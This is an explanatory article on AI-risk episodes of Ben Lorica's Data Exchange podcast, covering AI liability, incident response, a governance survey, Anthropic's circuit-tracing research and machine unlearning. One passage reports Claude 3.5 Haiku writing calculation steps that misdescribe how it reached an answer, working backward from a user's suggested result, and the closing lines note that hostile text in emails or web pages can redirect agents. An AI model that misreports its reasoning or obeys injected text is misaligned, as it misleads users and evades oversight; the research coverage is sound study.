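# Ben Lorica's Data Exchange podcast interviews on AI safety and governance

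## The podcast, its host and the available record

The Data Exchange is a podcast about data and artificial intelligence that Ben Lorica, a mathematician by training, has hosted since 2019. Lorica makes it mostly for people who build or buy AI systems, and most episodes cover topics from that work, such as databases, chips, coding software, and why some promising pilot projects never reach customers. A minority of episodes cover what can go wrong with AI and who is responsible for it. Guests have discussed legal liability, attacks on AI systems, the inner workings of language models, and the rules that governments might set for companies that train the largest models.

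Five terms come up throughout. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks that a company or state uses to control how people build and use AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An AI agent is a model that completes a task by using software tools over several steps. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

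### Lorica's career and the show's history

Lorica received a doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1992, with a thesis on differential geometry and orbits in mechanical systems, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Benjamin Lorica*. He then taught for some years at the University of California, Davis, and at California State University, Monterey Bay, where he was the founding chair of the statistics and mathematics department. According to *Trends in data and AI* (2022), from the podcast Orchestrate all the Things, Lorica was among the first generation of data scientists, leaving academia for work with more practical consequences before the term "data science" existed, and was later chief data scientist at O'Reilly, the technical book publisher.

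At O'Reilly, Lorica founded the O'Reilly Data Show, a fortnightly interview podcast, and hosted 136 episodes over five years. The Data Exchange is effectively its successor. It belongs to Gradient Flow, the firm Lorica founded, which describes both shows as "a series of informal conversations" with researchers, practitioners and writers. Lorica also still interviews people for an O'Reilly podcast, *Generative AI in the Real World*.

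Gradient Flow's *Disclosure*, which the firm last updated in August 2026, lists Lorica as co-chair of the AI Conference and the Agent Conference, and as the Linux Foundation's strategic content chair for AI. He formerly sat on McKinsey's technology council and on a generative AI task force at the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense.

The show's page on the podcast host Buzzsprout, Lorica's *The Data Exchange with Ben Lorica* (2019), listed 371 episodes in October 2026. It had listed 308 a year earlier, so new episodes come out a little more than once a week. The latest guests in autumn 2026 were typical: the technology chief of Thomson Reuters on why the company built its own model, the head of a games studio, and the head of a firm that wants to replace the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

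### How many episodes concern risk

*The Data Exchange with Ben Lorica* released fifty episodes between 21 August 2025 and 28 May 2026. By a rough count from Lorica's episode list, six of them (12 per cent) have a title or public description that uses a word for security, governance, regulation or risk in reference to AI.

The rule is crude and misses two interviews that are clearly on the subject. One is with Emmanuel Ameisen, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, research that explains a model's output by examining the computation inside it. The other is with Ben Luria, chief executive of Hirundo, a company that works on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds certain data or shows certain behaviour. Including these two brings the count to eight, or 16 per cent, with a total running time of a little over five hours.

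| Date | Episode | Speaking with Lorica | Format | Word that meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Aug 2025 | 2025 AI Governance Survey | David Talby | survey presentation | governance, risk |
| 6 Sep 2025 | Why China's Engineering Culture Gives Them an AI Advantage | Evangelos Simoudis | quick take | regulation |
| 20 Nov 2025 | How Language Models Actually Think | Emmanuel Ameisen, Anthropic | interview | none; added for interpretability |
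| 18 Dec 2025 | The Developer's Guide to LLM Security | Steve Wilson, Exabeam | interview | security |
| 15 Jan 2026 | Teaching AI How to Forget | Ben Luria, Hirundo | interview | none; added for unlearning |
| 29 Jan 2026 | The Rise of the Machine Identity | Jason Martin, Permiso Security | interview | securing |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Securing the "YOLO" Era of AI Agents | Jason Martin, HiddenLayer | interview | security |
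| 18 Apr 2026 | Why Your AI Committee Might Be Your Biggest AI Problem | Evangelos Simoudis | quick take | governance |

(The two Jason Martins are different people.)

A looser standard could also include the episodes on monitoring agents in production, testing AI-written code, making data systems safe for agents, and export controls for AI chips, plus a couple whose title or description mentions trust. The total would then be about fourteen, still under a third. Including the thirteen episodes just before this period would hardly change the share because, going by their titles, only one, on the security of voice systems, would count.

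The podcast mostly covers risk as a problem for the company that deploys a model, such as when someone breaks into the model, it leaks information, or nobody is in charge of it. Neither "alignment" nor "AI safety" appears in the fifty titles and descriptions, though "superintelligence" appears in an episode about software that proves theorems. Wider questions about frontier labs come up mainly in conversations about current events. This was already the case in June 2024, when Lorica devoted part of a "Monthly Roundup" to SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models.

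### Reading questions and statements

Of the 50 episodes, 38 are guest interviews. Nine are quick takes, in which Lorica and the investor Evangelos Simoudis of Synapse Partners discuss the news. These come out on Saturdays, about once a month. The other three are a presentation of a survey, a conference panel and a list of holiday books.

The formats differ greatly in how much they show about Lorica's own views. A first-person statement commits him to what he says. His interview questions show little more than what he thought worth raising, because an interviewer may ask a question out of conviction, to let a guest shine, or because listeners will be wondering about it.

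Lorica's questions in the Ameisen interview give limited evidence of his own views. O'Reilly published a transcript of what is probably the same conversation, which Lorica conducted for the publisher's own podcast, *Generative AI in the Real World*. At one point he asks whether application developers might one day get the equivalent of a debugger that flags when a model is going wrong. The question shows that he sees interpretability as a possible tool for developers, but not whether he expects such a tool to arrive. Near the start, he suggests that studying models is almost like biology, then asks Ameisen whether that is accurate. He offers this view tentatively, and it would be unfair to hold him to it.

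Ten minutes into the interview, Lorica stops asking questions and gives a fairly strong opinion. He says a model that is right 95 or 99 per cent of the time is "quite scary" if nobody knows when it will be wrong, and he would rather have one that is right 60 per cent of the time and know exactly when. Over a thousand answers, the 95 per cent model produces fifty errors that look like the correct answers, so a user has to check all thousand or accept the fifty errors. With the 60 per cent model, the user can take six hundred answers as they are and hand the other four hundred to a person. Lorica presents the idea as part of a wider discussion in the field, so it may not be original to him, though he states the preference as his own. A Data Exchange interview with the head of the software company Instabase was titled *Predictability Beats Accuracy in Enterprise AI*.

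Quick takes are the best place to look for Lorica's opinions, because he and Simoudis are both there to comment rather than to be interviewed. Simoudis's views should not be attributed to Lorica, though, and a brief "yes" from Lorica is weak evidence of agreement, since he may only be keeping the conversation moving. Episode titles are weaker evidence still. *Why Your AI Committee Might Be Your Biggest AI Problem* reads like a thesis, but it is hedged with "might" and was also written to attract listeners.

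In the survey episode, Lorica and David Talby present percentages based on other people's answers. Lorica's own view shows, if at all, in the questions the survey asked and the gaps the presenters chose to dwell on.

### What a reader can check

The easiest text to find for most episodes is a short description, often a single sentence. The whole summary of the Ameisen episode in Lorica's *How Language Models Actually Think* is that he "joins the podcast to demystify how large language models work". For a quick take, the description may be a list of topics. The description of Lorica's *Why Your AI Committee Might Be Your Biggest AI Problem* mentions friction between governance committees at the top of a company and "shadow IT" (tools that staff adopt without approval) lower down, but not whose side the two men took.

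Descriptions can also be wrong. The one for the quick take of 13 December 2025, *Is AI a Utility? Defining Usability and Public Trust*, repeats almost word for word the text for the 15 November episode about layoffs and data centres, apparently pasted in by mistake. Titles can be incomplete. The description of the September 2025 episode with China in its title opens with AI regulation, which a reader going by titles alone would miss. Any count based on titles and descriptions, including the one above, could be off by an episode or two.

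Show notes on the podcast's website give more detail. Lorica refers to them in his descriptions of 49 of the 50 episodes, all but the one on holiday books, and usually mentions that they link to many references. He first mentions a transcript on 7 May 2026, three weeks after the last episode in the table, so his descriptions of the eight episodes on risk refer to notes at most. A fuller text sometimes exists elsewhere, as it does for the Ameisen episode. O'Reilly made that transcript with the help of AI and edited it lightly, so it is a good guide to what the two men argued but a poor basis for conclusions that depend on a single word.

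### Guests with something to sell

Lorica introduces 17 of the 38 interviews as conversations with a founder or co-founder, and four more as conversations with a chief executive. This is normal for a podcast about technology products, but it is a problem when the subject is risk, because the person explaining the danger is often selling protection against it. Among the guests in the table's five interviews, Luria and the Permiso co-founder run companies that sell such protection. HiddenLayer, where the other Jason Martin directs adversarial research, sells security for AI models. Steve Wilson's employer, Exabeam, also sells security software, though he also leads a project at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. Ameisen's employer sells AI models.

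The pattern is easy to see in an interview Luria gave elsewhere, five months before appearing with Lorica. Asked by Kertai (2025), in *5 Qs with Ben Luria, CEO of Hirundo*, why faults in trained models are hard to fix, Luria said that removing particular information or behaviour after training is slow and expensive because the knowledge is spread through the whole network. Companies may therefore be left with models that retain private or copyrighted material. Luria immediately added that Hirundo had developed a solution.

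Luria's commercial interest does not make Luria wrong. People start companies around problems they have seen firsthand, and researchers with nothing to sell can test whether removal is that hard. The interest matters more when judging how often the problem does serious damage and whether the founder's product is better than a cheaper alternative, such as keeping private data out of the training set. Listeners should want independent evidence on both points. Guests deserve more trust when they speak against their own interest, as Ameisen did in telling Lorica that interpretability did not yet offer developers anything that would improve what they were building.

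Lorica also has business interests, which he openly acknowledges. Gradient Flow's disclosure page has headings for the companies he advises and those he has invested in. A quick take from September 2025 discusses lessons from the AI Conference, which he co-chairs. Gradient Flow says in its *Statement of Editorial Independence* that it makes its judgments and recommendations independently of sponsors and tries to avoid conflicts of interest. This is the firm's own account, and it addresses sponsors most directly, though Lorica's closer ties are to guests. He used to advise Luminos.Law, the law firm co-founded by Andrew Burt, who has come on the show to discuss legal liability for AI. Gradient Flow gives no dates for his advisory role.

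## Legal practice and a survey of companies

Andrew Burt, whose law firm Lorica once advised, gave The Data Exchange five interviews between June 2020 and February 2025. He made nearly the same basic point each time, that a company relying on AI will sooner or later harm someone with it and should decide beforehand who will deal with that. The remedy he recommended changed as his business went from a law firm to a software company.

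### Why a law firm

The first interview came out on 4 June 2020, about two months after Burt and the data scientist Patrick Hall opened BNH.ai, a law firm that took only AI work. Burt had earlier advised the head of the FBI's Cyber Division on policy, according to ZwillGen's *Andrew Burt*. Lorica's *Identifying and mitigating liabilities and risks associated with AI* (2020) covers why a law firm is the right vehicle for managing AI risks, and the legal profession's long experience with risk and regulation. Burt told another podcast, Changelog, that companies could do data science well only if legal and technical experts worked closely together. He said the firm had opened in the only place in the country where lawyers and non-lawyers could run a law firm together.

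Burt and Hall had made the case at more length a few weeks earlier, in O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020). They argued that existing law already applies to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, expects companies to keep reasonable security, and a company that falls short can owe hundreds of millions of dollars after a breach. They also pointed to legal privilege, which keeps some communications between lawyers and clients out of court. An engineer's frank memo about a biased model may become evidence against the company, but the inquiry may stay confidential if a lawyer directs it.

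Only the second argument really favours a law firm over a consultancy or an in-house lawyer. It is also in tension with the same article's advice that companies report their AI incidents publicly so others can learn from them. Burt and Hall concede that liability makes such reporting difficult.

By the second interview, on 27 May 2021, the firm had been advising clients for a year. The title of Lorica's *How Companies Are Investing in AI Risk and Liability Minimization* (2021) implies that companies had begun to spend money on the problem, but the description doesn't include their names or the amounts. An analysis the firm did with In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, is better evidence of the firm's thinking that year. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) reports that they looked at 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 per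 cent, about 160, involved no attacker. This supports Burt's view that companies should worry about ordinary failure as well as hackers. But all 169 cases had appeared in the media, and a company can keep a theft of its model quiet more easily than a chatbot's insult to a customer, so the true share of attacks may be higher.

### What Lorica asked in the Juniper discussion

The fullest record of Lorica questioning Burt is Juniper Networks' *Responsible & Trustworthy AI*, a video and transcript of a Twitter Spaces conversation, not an episode of the podcast. Juniper, which makes networking equipment, sponsored the conversation, and its chief AI officer, Bob Friday, was the other guest. The page is undated, but the speakers mention events due the following January that place the conversation in 2022.

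Lorica opened by asking Burt "what is your definition of trust" and soon asked what data teams should do about it. Burt defined trust as the probability that a system does what its user expects. His most practical advice was to let users flag bad decisions, let operators override them, and have every team document its models in the same way. He also recommended monitoring models after launch, which he said teams often neglect because they care most about accuracy and quick deployment. Lorica reminded Burt of his earlier opinion that data teams were "still a little resistant" to checklists and extra tools. Burt partly agreed, saying that lawyers were "crashing the AI party".

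Lorica had also gone through job postings before the talk, and found that companies hiring for responsible AI mostly wanted people for security and privacy. Burt's clients worried far more about fairness and privacy, and called about incidents of those kinds. Both observations could be right, because job postings show what companies plan for, while a law firm hears about failures that already break a law, and laws against discrimination are old. A speaker who is almost certainly Lorica (the transcript has no speaker labels) then joked that many of the concerns were still theoretical, since people could not name a real case of someone extracting a model.

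Much of the conversation was about the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress had ordered the framework, and Burt's firm had a NIST research grant to help with it. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and procedures across the organisation. The other three apply to a particular AI system. "Map" means working out what the system is for and whom it could hurt, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the results.

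The framework is voluntary, but Burt expected it to succeed because NIST's earlier work had helped to standardise cybersecurity. When Lorica asked about feedback, Burt said some organisations found the draft too lax and others too detailed, which suggested to him that it struck a reasonable balance. That is weak evidence, since a standard can be too lax on some points and too detailed on others.

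### Generative AI and the FTC

By the third interview, on 31 August 2023, ChatGPT had brought generative AI into ordinary companies, NIST had published the final framework, and the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI. Burt's firm was now called Luminos.Law. Lorica's *Navigating the Risk Landscape* (2023) lists the investigation and the framework among the topics.

The argument appears more fully in Gradient Flow's *What We Can Learn from the FTC's OpenAI Probe*, a newsletter for which Lorica consulted "my friends at Luminos.Law". It advises AI teams to treat the FTC's letter to OpenAI as a checklist and prepare their own answers. The letter asked about confidently worded false statements in model outputs, leaks of personal information, control over a model's responses, and the division of responsibilities within the company. The newsletter recommends acting early so that teams have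 a record of how they handled each risk to show a regulator. Lorica thought too few teams were keeping such records.

This advice is sensible and inexpensive to follow, but the newsletter goes too far when it says the FTC is advising on specific safeguards. An investigator's questions show which problems it is looking for, but they don't establish what the law requires. The newsletter also recommends Luminos.Law's audits.

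### How AI incident response works

The fourth interview, on 18 July 2024, was about incident response, a prepared procedure for detecting, containing and repairing harm. Burt had spun off a second company that spring, a venture-funded maker of governance software called Luminos.AI, according to Andrews in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*.

Lorica had helped to promote Luminos.AI. Three weeks before the episode, Burt, Lorica and Burt's co-founder Mike Schiller argued in *What is an AI Alignment Platform?* (2024) that companies need a single product to manage all their AI risks, and presented Luminos.AI as that product. The article uses "alignment" to mean keeping a model within the law and company policy, and explicitly sets aside speculation about artificial general intelligence. Lorica's written account of the interview, Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response*, also recommends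 that readers adopt a "unified AI alignment platform". It links to the earlier article and calls Burt's companies builders of risk tools, but does not spell out that Lorica had co-written a promotion for one of them.

A company can follow the procedure without buying anything. Burt borrowed its six phases from traditional incident response, and *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists actions for each. In an invented example, a pharmacy's chatbot starts telling customers that they can safely combine a cold remedy with paracetamol tablets, although the remedy already contains paracetamol.

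1. Preparation. Before launch, the pharmacy decides that any wrong advice about doses counts as an incident. It chooses a response team from engineering, legal and public relations, and names the person who can switch the chatbot off.
2. Identification. Customers can flag an answer, and a pharmacist reads a sample of conversations every day. Two complaints arrive on a Monday, and a search of the logs turns up more answers like them.
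3. Containment. That afternoon the team blocks questions about doses and sends them to a human pharmacist. Staff contact the customers who got the bad advice, and engineers save the logs.
4. Eradication. Engineers find that a model update has stopped the chatbot from checking ingredients. They fix this, test the new version on many questions about doses, and check other products that use the same model.
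5. Recovery. The pharmacy compares the repaired chatbot's error rate with its normal rate, then reopens the feature to a few customers before the rest.
6. Lessons learned. The team writes up what happened and makes the ingredient test compulsory before every future update.

Burt emphasizes containment most, because finding the cause can take weeks or months. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 2,000 questions about doses a day and gets one in 200 dangerously wrong. If the engineers need three weeks to find the cause and the chatbot stays on, it gives 210 dangerous answers. Blocking the questions on the first day keeps the number to about ten. The pharmacy can block them that quickly only if it has already decided who may block the feature and where the questions will go. Brennen recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before it goes into use.

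Burt and Hall gave three reasons in 2020 for having a separate procedure for AI. A model gets worse as the world changes and its training data becomes outdated, even if nobody touches the code. Its complexity makes the cause of an error hard to find. And because it works with probabilities, some wrong answers are normal. Another reason, from the 2024 account, is that security teams are used to finding and removing an intruder, but most AI incidents don't involve one. An incident also may not set off an alarm, so many companies learn about a failure from social media.

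Some of this contrast is between AI and cybersecurity, not between AI and ordinary software. Lorica's own opening example, for instance, is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airlines, banks and shops around the world the day after the episode came out. The failure involved ordinary software and no attacker, yet it also called for quick containment and a careful repair. Microsoft says in its guidance that most fundamentals of incident response still apply to AI. It also warns that a gap in a safety filter can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees one.

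A stronger difference is that somebody has to judge whether an AI system has failed at all. A crashed computer is plainly broken, but a slightly biased answer may or may not count as an incident. Burt and Hall define an incident broadly, as any behaviour by a model that could cause harm, expected or not. To decide which cases deserve attention, they borrow a measure from banking called materiality, which is the harm an error would do multiplied by its probability. A model that misses tumours has high materiality if it works alone, and lower materiality if a radiologist also checks the scans. AI incidents still have no agreed definition, as the security nonprofit OWASP noted in a July 2025 guide quoted by Mayer Brown (2026).

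### Legal approval as the main barrier

Burt sold the law firm to ZwillGen, a larger technology practice, on 31 December 2024. He was chief executive of the software company when he returned to the podcast on 6 February 2025. Lorica's *Why Legal Hurdles Are the Biggest Barrier to AI Adoption* (2025), the fifth interview, makes the claim in its title.

Burt (2025) gives the reasoning in a post from the week before, *A Data Scientist and a Lawyer Walk Into… Two Different Bars*. The post opens by calling the law the biggest barrier to AI adoption, but the rest of its argument is about paperwork between departments. A data scientist asks whether a model may go live. The lawyer wants a written description, which takes a week to gather from several systems. A week later the lawyer asks whether anyone tested the model for bias. Nobody did, and by day 21 the data scientist is asking which tests to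 use and the lawyer has to find out. Burt says the process usually takes three to six months. Companies then either skip the review and deploy risky systems, or do it properly and fall behind. Burt's company sells software that automates the approval.

Burt and colleagues had made a weaker claim seven months earlier, in June 2024. They described risk as one of the main barriers, citing "survey after survey" without naming any, and put the typical wait at two to six months. Both estimates of the delay come from Burt's own clients, who are not typical companies. As he said in the Juniper discussion, people don't tend to call lawyers unless they are worried about getting into trouble. Companies with a quick approval process, or none, have less reason to hire him.

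### The 2025 AI Governance Survey

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, which began eight days after that episode, offers a partial check. It ran online from 14 February to 29 May 2025 and had 351 respondents. Lorica presented the results on the podcast with David Talby, chief executive of Pacific AI, which sells AI governance products and paid for the survey. Gradient Flow, which conducted the survey, cites its policy of editorial independence, but Talby had an interest in results showing that companies were unprepared.

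Thirty per cent of respondents said their organisation had generative AI in production, meaning in real use and not on trial. Another 61 per cent were still evaluating or experimenting. Lorica's episode description, *2025 AI Governance Survey*, applies the 30 per cent figure to "AI models", which would also include older systems such as fraud detectors. Gradient Flow excluded organisations with no active interest in generative AI from the governance questions, which left 316 respondents.

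| Share of respondents reporting | All | Small (up to 500 staff) | Medium (501 to 5,000) | Large (over 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in production | 30% | not published | not published | not published |
| Several such systems in production | 13% | 4% | not published | 19% |
| A policy on AI use | 75% | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| A role or office for AI governance | 59% | 36% | 64% | 62% |
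| Monitoring of AI in production | 48% | 9% or 29% | not published | not published |
| An AI incident response playbook | 54% | 36% | 62% | 51% |

The report gives two figures for monitoring at small companies, 9 per cent in the key findings and 29 per cent in the conclusion. Either is arithmetically possible given the overall figure of 48 per cent, so neither is safe to quote alone.

For a random sample of 351, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 30 per cent figure is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 351), or 0.048, so the true share would probably lie between about 25 and 35 per cent. The margins are wider for company sizes. If the 316 respondents divide by size as the full sample did, about 130 worked at medium companies and 80 at large ones, and a gap of up to about 14 points between those groups could be due to chance. The surprising lead of medium companies over large ones in incident playbooks,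 62 per cent to 51, is within that range, but the 26-point gap between medium and small companies is larger.

But the sample was not random. Gradient Flow recruited through its own newsletter, Pacific AI's newsletter, industry partners and online advertising, and people chose whether to answer. If only 20 per cent of companies had generative AI in production, but their staff were 1.7 times as likely to respond, the survey would still show 30 per cent. A sample of 35,000 would show the same figure, with a tiny margin of error. Readers of newsletters about AI and its governance probably work at companies that use AI more than average and do more to govern it, so the figures for policies and playbooks may well be too high for companies in general.

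The yes-or-no questions are another weakness, as Gradient Flow acknowledges. A playbook could be a rehearsed plan or two paragraphs in a security manual. While 54 per cent said they had one, only 16 per cent had tools for reporting AI incidents, so many of these plans may be weak at identification, where the pharmacy's response began. Only 30 per cent of respondents said their development teams had received education on the NIST framework, more than two years after its publication.

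The survey can't directly test Burt's claim about adoption, because it asked about obstacles to AI governance instead. The most common answer was pressure to get products to market, given by 45 per cent of all respondents and 56 per cent of technical leaders, followed by lack of budget (34 per cent) and lack of knowledge (33 per cent). This fits Burt's argument that companies under pressure skip the review, but it fits poorly with his argument that lawyers hold adoption back. Lawyers aren't holding back adoption at a company that rushes past them, and only 45 per cent of respondents reported a process for evaluating the risks of AI projects.

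The need for legal approval could still explain why some organisations, particularly large ones with sensitive data, are stuck at the experimental stage, but so could cost. In the newsletter that reprinted the article by Burt and colleagues, Lorica also listed his own problems with generative AI and attributed slow adoption to high costs and uncertain returns. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey companies about particular stalled projects and how long each had waited for legal approval, a budget or a working model.

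In a later interview with Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy, Burt complained about governance committees that need fifteen people to sign off, a subject Lorica and Simoudis took up in April 2026. But he also described a different problem, saying that privacy staff who once had six months' notice of a new AI system now get three weeks, or learn that the company's agents are "already out the door".

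## Research and security findings brought by guests

Burt told companies to contain an AI failure before looking for its cause, because the search can take weeks. Emmanuel Ameisen, who appeared on The Data Exchange on 20 November 2025, studies those causes. His team at Anthropic traces the steps inside a language model that lead to a particular answer. The team described the method and its failures in two long papers in March 2025, so a listener can compare most of what Ameisen told Lorica with the experiments. Over the next three months, other guests discussed machine unlearning and the security of agents, and their claims are harder to check.

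### How circuit tracing works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one it passes numbers through many layers of artificial neurons. Looking at single neurons explains little, because each usually has several unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because models have more concepts to represent than neurons.

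The researchers first replace part of the model with a second network that is easier to read. This network, a "cross-layer transcoder", is trained to imitate the layers that process information at each token, and its units are called features. The training penalises differences from the original's output. It also penalises having many features active at once, which makes the copy readable. The largest copy, for a lightweight model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on an average token. To find out what a feature stands for, the researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly.

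The copy is rough. In tests on a smaller research model, with the easiest tokens left out, its first choice for the next token matched the original's only half the time. The researchers therefore add a correction for the copy's errors on each prompt they study. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

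Next, the researchers work out how the features affect one another. With attention frozen, each direct effect is a product, A = a × w, where a is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of its connection to the second. The effects on a feature add up, and it becomes active if the total passes a threshold.

Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, so if the threshold is 3, "say Austin" becomes active only when both are present. An attribution graph shows all these effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers cut the unimportant ones and group similar features by hand.

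The graph describes the copy, so the last step is to test the graph against the real model. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed Haiku's Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which memorising the sentence about Dallas would not explain. They also found signs of a shortcut straight to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use memory and reasoning side by side.

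One good example could be luck, so Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check, comparing the predicted effect of one feature on another with the actual effect of switching the first one off. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predictions ranked all the effects correctly. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

### Planning, shared concepts and invented answers

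According to the O'Reilly transcript, Lorica asked for examples of surprising behaviour, and Ameisen's first was planning. He said models often choose words several tokens ahead, and presumably a few sentences ahead, although they produce only one token at a time.

The evidence comes from rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they forced "rabbit" or "green" on a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the team had set out to show that the model did not plan, which makes the result more convincing. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they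 examined. The experiment also covers only a single line of verse, so Ameisen is still guessing that the model plans over several sentences.

His second example was that the same neurons respond to "somebody is tall" in English and in French. The researchers tested this by asking Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. They had to turn the new features up to six times their normal strength. The languages share only some features, and they share the most in the middle layers. The first and last layers depend heavily on the language, and English works as a sort of default.

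The most important finding for people who build products is about invented answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, and it declined to answer. Features for "can't answer" seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which switch the refusal off. When the researchers activated those features for Batkin, Haiku named sports more or less at random, including chess.

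This mechanism can also fail without interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model refused to answer, which is good evidence for one cause of this particular invented answer. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be unnaturally strong, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

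Ameisen also told Lorica that a model's written reasoning can misdescribe how it reached an answer. In the paper's example, a user asks Haiku for help with a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot work out, and suggests a result. Haiku writes out steps that look like a calculation, but the graph shows it working backwards from the user's number. Lorica had asked how reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, differ from other models. Ameisen replied that the team had not studied this in depth, then presented the finding as a warning about reasoning models. The warning is sensible, but Haiku is not a reasoning model, so these experiments support it only by analogy.

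### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even then, according to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Neither the success rate nor the time required came up in the conversation with Lorica.

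An outside summary, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, says the method reveals whether a model reasons or takes a shortcut, but this is true only for prompts on which the method works.

The largest gap in the graph concerns attention. Because the researchers freeze it, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model picks (B), 1945, and the graph traces this to a feature that marks (B) as the correct option, but does not show how the model identified it as correct. The corrections leave another gap. When the model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost everything in the graph was correction, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graph also omits inactive features, although the account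 of invented answers depends on a refusal that fails to happen.

Other groups have since been able to try the method. *circuit-tracer*, a free tool available on PyPI, draws attribution graphs and lets users change features and see how the output changes. It requires a model with trained transcoders, so developers cannot use it on closed models they access through an API. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Outside replication is valuable here because Anthropic had built the tool, chosen the examples and studied its own model.

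### Lorica's questions to Ameisen

Lorica asked whether the field was close to a principled explanation of why models invent answers, whether features change between generations of models, and whether people or software pick out the concepts. He also said he would prefer a less accurate model whose errors he could predict. Ameisen agreed, then conceded that researchers cannot clearly see from a model's internals that it is making something up. They can see that it treats a name as familiar, but how to tell whether the facts that follow are real was still an open research question.

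Lorica also asked what three slides Ameisen would show developers, and how a team should choose between rewriting prompts and training a model further. Ameisen recommended writing down about 100 examples of good and bad output, which takes an afternoon, then improving the prompt, and training further only if everything else fails. He said he would have given the same advice before he studied the insides of models, so it comes from his earlier work training models at Anthropic, and circuit tracing adds little to it.

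The advice is still good, within limits. If a fault affects one answer in 100, a set of 100 random examples has a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of missing it. A team worried about rare, serious errors needs more examples, or a set that concentrates on the dangerous cases.

### Machine unlearning

Ameisen told Lorica that even when researchers know exactly how an error arises, they correct it by training the model on different examples. Ben Luria of Hirundo, the guest on 15 January 2026, sells unlearning as a more direct fix. In *Teaching AI How to Forget*, Lorica describes the subject as the "emerging necessity" of unlearning for companies, and so assumes much of what a buyer would want Luria to prove.

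Unlearning data and unlearning behaviour raise different problems. In *Machine Unlearning/Making AI Forget*, a statement to the World Intellectual Property Organization, Luria (2025) discussed copyrighted data. Luria accepted that developers would ideally keep copyrighted material out of the training data, but said most companies prefer to deal with problems after someone flags them. That approach helps only owners who discover that a model contains their work.

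In *Machine unlearning*, Koetsier reports Hirundo's claim that it can halve hallucinations (invented answers). This is the vendor's own figure, and it is hard to judge without the number of correct answers before and after. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 100, making it more cautious might halve the errors to 50 but also reduce the correct answers to 600. Many customers would consider that a worse product.

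Testing whether data has been removed is harder. Suppose a bank finds that a model trained on its emails can recite a customer's address. After the repair, a tester can ask for the address directly, rephrase the question, switch languages and ask about related facts. The tester should also check that the model still does its ordinary work. The best comparison is with a model trained from scratch without that customer's emails, since the two should behave alike if the removal was perfect. But unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. A test that takes less computing is to train the repaired model briefly on related material that doesn't contain the address. If the model can then recite the address, it had retained some trace of it.

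None of these tests can show that nothing remains. If 1,000 varied questions produce no leak, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar questions would. But someone looking for the address will ask different questions, and needs only one to work.

A model's refusal to answer is also poor evidence that a fact has been removed. In Anthropic's experiments, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features on the Michael Jordan question, and Haiku sometimes replied as though it were unsure, even though they had deleted none of the model's information about Jordan. Looking inside the model might one day show whether a fact is gone, but the method gives good insight into only a quarter of prompts, so it cannot yet confirm removal. A bank that keeps addresses in an ordinary database for the model to look up can delete a record and check the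 result much more easily.

### Securing agents

A chatbot can leak an address in its replies, but an AI agent can also send the address to someone or delete the file it came from. The central weakness of agents is that they process instructions and outside material, such as emails and web pages, as the same kind of text, so a hostile message may redirect them.

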